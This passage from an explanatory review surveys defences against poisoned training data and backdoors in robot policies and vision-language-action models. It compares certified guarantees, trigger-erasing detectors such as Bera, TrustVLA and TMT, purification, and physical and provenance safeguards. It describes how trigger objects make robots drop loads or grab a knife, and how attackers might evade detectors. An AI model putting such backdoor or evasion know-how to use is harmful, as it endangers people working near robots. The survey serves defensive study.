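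All three tasks have a short list of actions. Voting works less well when one policy moves the robot's hand 3.9 millimetres and another moves it 4.1, because the two count as different actions. Wu and colleagues also calculated a minimum total reward by following every sequence of actions that the poison could cause. This calculation requires an environment with no randomness, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task.

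### A guarantee for continuous movement

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) extended guarantees to continuous movement using differential privacy, a technique developed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its data. Training limits each recording's influence on every update and adds random noise, so changing a few recordings can only slightly change how likely training is to produce any particular policy.

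If the total reward always lies between 0 and b, the expected rewards with poisoned and clean data satisfy

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) × [J(clean) − bδ]

where ε grows with the number of changed recordings and shrinks as training adds more noise, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. Suppose a policy trained on clean data averages 80 points out of 100. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, poisoning can't push the average below about 48. At ε = 1, the minimum is about 29.

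On *Freeway*, Liu and colleagues could guarantee at least half the normal reward with 7.17% of the recordings poisoned, or about 70 of 976. COPA's equivalent figure was 0.008%, but it applies to one particular run of the game rather than the average over many. Liu and colleagues also obtained a guarantee for a simulated two-legged runner with continuous movements.

The noise makes the policy worse even without an attack. For the runner, the average reward fell from 96.5 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at three increasing noise levels. On *Breakout*, the strongest noise reduced one algorithm's score from 385 to 268 and another's from 389 to 103.

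For continuous movement, the guarantee covers only the average reward, and the experiments measured that reward without any trigger. A robot that inserts a plug 95% of the time, but always drops it when a red cup is nearby, could satisfy this guarantee. To limit the harm from this backdoor, the developer would have to know about the cup and measure the reward with it present. Liu and colleagues also guarantee individual actions, as COPA does, but again only when the policy chooses from a list of actions.

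### Erasing the trigger from the camera image

Other defences try to stop a backdoor from activating if the policy already contains one. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) present Bera, which looks for the trigger inside the VLA. The VLA divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Bera flags a patch if its token is far from those in clean recordings and the network's later layers also give that token unusual weight. It blanks out the flagged patches, and a separate network fills them in from the rest of the image. The VLA then chooses an action from the repaired image.

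Li and colleagues tested Bera on two VLAs and four real-robot tasks, with 30 trials each. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. When it was present, the robot took the attacker's unsafe action in 90–97% of trials without Bera and 3–13% with it. When the trigger was absent, Bera reduced task success by at most one trial in 30.

Even when a defence prevents the unsafe action, the robot doesn't always take the right one. With the trigger present, one of the VLAs completed 67% to 83% of its trials under Bera, compared with 77% to 93% without the trigger. Bera also worked less well against a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene, than against the checkerboard. It can't remove a trigger that isn't in the image, such as a phrase or the arm's pose.

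*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether a suspicious image region matters. It estimates how uncertain the VLA is about each patch at each layer. In the two attacks studied, the trigger made this uncertainty unusually varied across the image in the first layer and unusually uniform in later layers. TrustVLA combines such signs into a score and uses clean attempts to set an alarm threshold. After an alarm, it covers small regions, at most about 6% of the image, until it finds one whose removal returns the score to normal. It then fills in that region. If no region works, the system enters a fail-safe mode.

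In simulation, TrustVLA missed 11 of 4,000 triggered episodes and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones. It reduced the share of task success lost to the trigger from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE, the attack designed to survive clean fine-tuning. Compressing the images or adding noise to them had no effect on either attack.

Fu and colleagues also tried TrustVLA on a real arm, with a purple block as the trigger:

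| Task, 30 attempts each | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Place and stack blocks | 28 | 1 | 24 |

### Detecting a backdoor during unfamiliar tasks

A detector trained on a few tasks may flag a new task as an attack. *TMT* (2026) addresses this with two networks trained only on clean attempts. One checks whether the tokens entering the VLA look normal, given the previous observation. The other predicts how the tokens change from one layer to the next, and a large error suggests that the VLA is processing them abnormally. An anomaly found by either network is enough to trigger an alert.

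The researchers trained TMT on three simulated tasks and tested it on others. They used three attacks: BadVLA; the goal-oriented attack by Zhou and colleagues, which makes the robot handle a different object; and DropVLA, which makes the gripper open at the wrong time. They also adapted TrustVLA and nine other detectors for comparison.

| Attack | TMT: triggered attempts detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: triggered attempts detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
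|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Goal-oriented | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In a competing team's comparison, TrustVLA had a perfect score against BadVLA, one of the two attacks its designers had studied, but was useless against the other two attacks tested. The team may not have found TrustVLA's best settings, although the perfect score on BadVLA suggests that they adapted the defence correctly.

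TMT's own results depend on the software having already detected and confirmed a suspicious attempt at a familiar task, because only after that does it choose the pair of neighbouring layers that its second network monitors. On unfamiliar tasks, the first network alone caught only 0.6% of the goal-oriented attacks and 15.2% of the DropVLA ones. A developer whose robot had never encountered the trigger would therefore start with much weaker protection.

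Even a low false alarm rate can cause many needless stops when triggers are rare. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 attempts, a robot with a false alarm rate of 0.6% would stop without cause about 600 times for each real activation, and at 8.6%, about 8,600 times. Operators might then start to ignore the alarm. Alarms can also come too late. Against DropVLA, TMT's alarm came on average almost six rounds of action selection after the trigger appeared, by which time the robot might already have dropped what it was holding.

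On a real robot arm, TMT detected every goal-oriented attack on two unfamiliar tasks, with no false alarms in 30 clean attempts per task. RND, a much older general-purpose detector, did equally well, so this test doesn't show an advantage for TMT's design.

### Removing a trigger once someone has found it

*TMT* also describes a way to repair the policy, called purification. A frozen copy of the backdoored VLA acts as the teacher and a second copy as the student. The researchers run two versions of the same simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher chooses actions based on the clean version, and the researchers apply them in both. The student learns to produce the teacher's action from either view.

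| Attack | Success without trigger, before | Success without trigger, after | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
| Goal-oriented | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.5% |

These preliminary results are far better than those of clean fine-tuning, which left much of several backdoors in place. Purification probably works better mainly because it trains the policy on the trigger itself, but the developer must therefore already know the trigger and be able to reproduce it. A run-time alarm could provide the first clue to the trigger, although a policy with two backdoors might keep the one that nobody had found.

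### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows how a developer checks for poison can try to evade those checks. Of the three run-time defences, only TrustVLA has been tested against such an attacker. Fu and colleagues trained two backdoored models to evade it and ran 50 triggered episodes with each. TrustVLA detected all 100 activations and raised no false alarms. The trigger reduced task success by 6.3% for one model and not at all for the other. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one attack and one set of simulated tasks, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that TrustVLA can withstand such attackers in general.

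| Defence | Tested on | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | Simulated and real arms | No attacks tested |
| Density-ratio weighting | Simulated walking and running robots | No |
| COPA | Games and simulated driving | The proof covers any attacker within the limit |
| Noisy training (Liu and colleagues) | Games and a simulated runner | The proof covers any attacker within the limit |
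| Bera | Real robots | No |
| TrustVLA | Simulated and real arms | Yes, two models in simulation |
| TMT | Simulated and real arms | No |

### Limits on movement and records of origin

A speed limit or collision check acts on a policy's commands, so it works the same way whether a bad command comes from a mistake or a backdoor. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which makes any collision less harmful. Hughes's flexible gripper made safety stops rarer with the same policy, which suggests that hardware can reduce the effect of wrong movements, though that policy had no backdoor.

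Such limits can't stop harm from normal movements, like the dropped loads in Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' experiment. In a test on a real robot in *TMT*, an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot and carry it to the middle of the workspace. An arm could do that slowly, without touching anything else. Preventing it would require a rule about which objects the robot may hold, and a reliable way to recognise them that doesn't depend on the compromised policy.

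A physical check can also keep a trigger from appearing. In *State Backdoor*, the trigger is an altered starting pose of the robot arm. Judging from how the attack works, a controller that returned the arm to a fixed position and verified its joint angles before each attempt should block it, as long as the check's tolerance was smaller than the attacker's change to the pose.

A provenance record lists who made each recording, when, and on which robot. It can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which no longer matches if someone later adds a red square to the images. The fingerprint can't reveal poison that was already there when the file was registered, such as a trigger object on the table. The record is more useful once someone has discovered an attack, because the developer can find everything else from the same source, delete it, and retrain from a checkpoint made before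 that data arrived. With RECAP, which starts every round from the same pretrained model, the developer would also need to know what data that model was trained on.

Provenance could also strengthen COPA's guarantee. If all of one contributor's recordings went into the same group, that person could change at most one vote, however many recordings they uploaded. In the example with 34 votes for sliding and 12 for pressing, changing the result would take at least eleven malicious contributors, or one person with eleven accounts.
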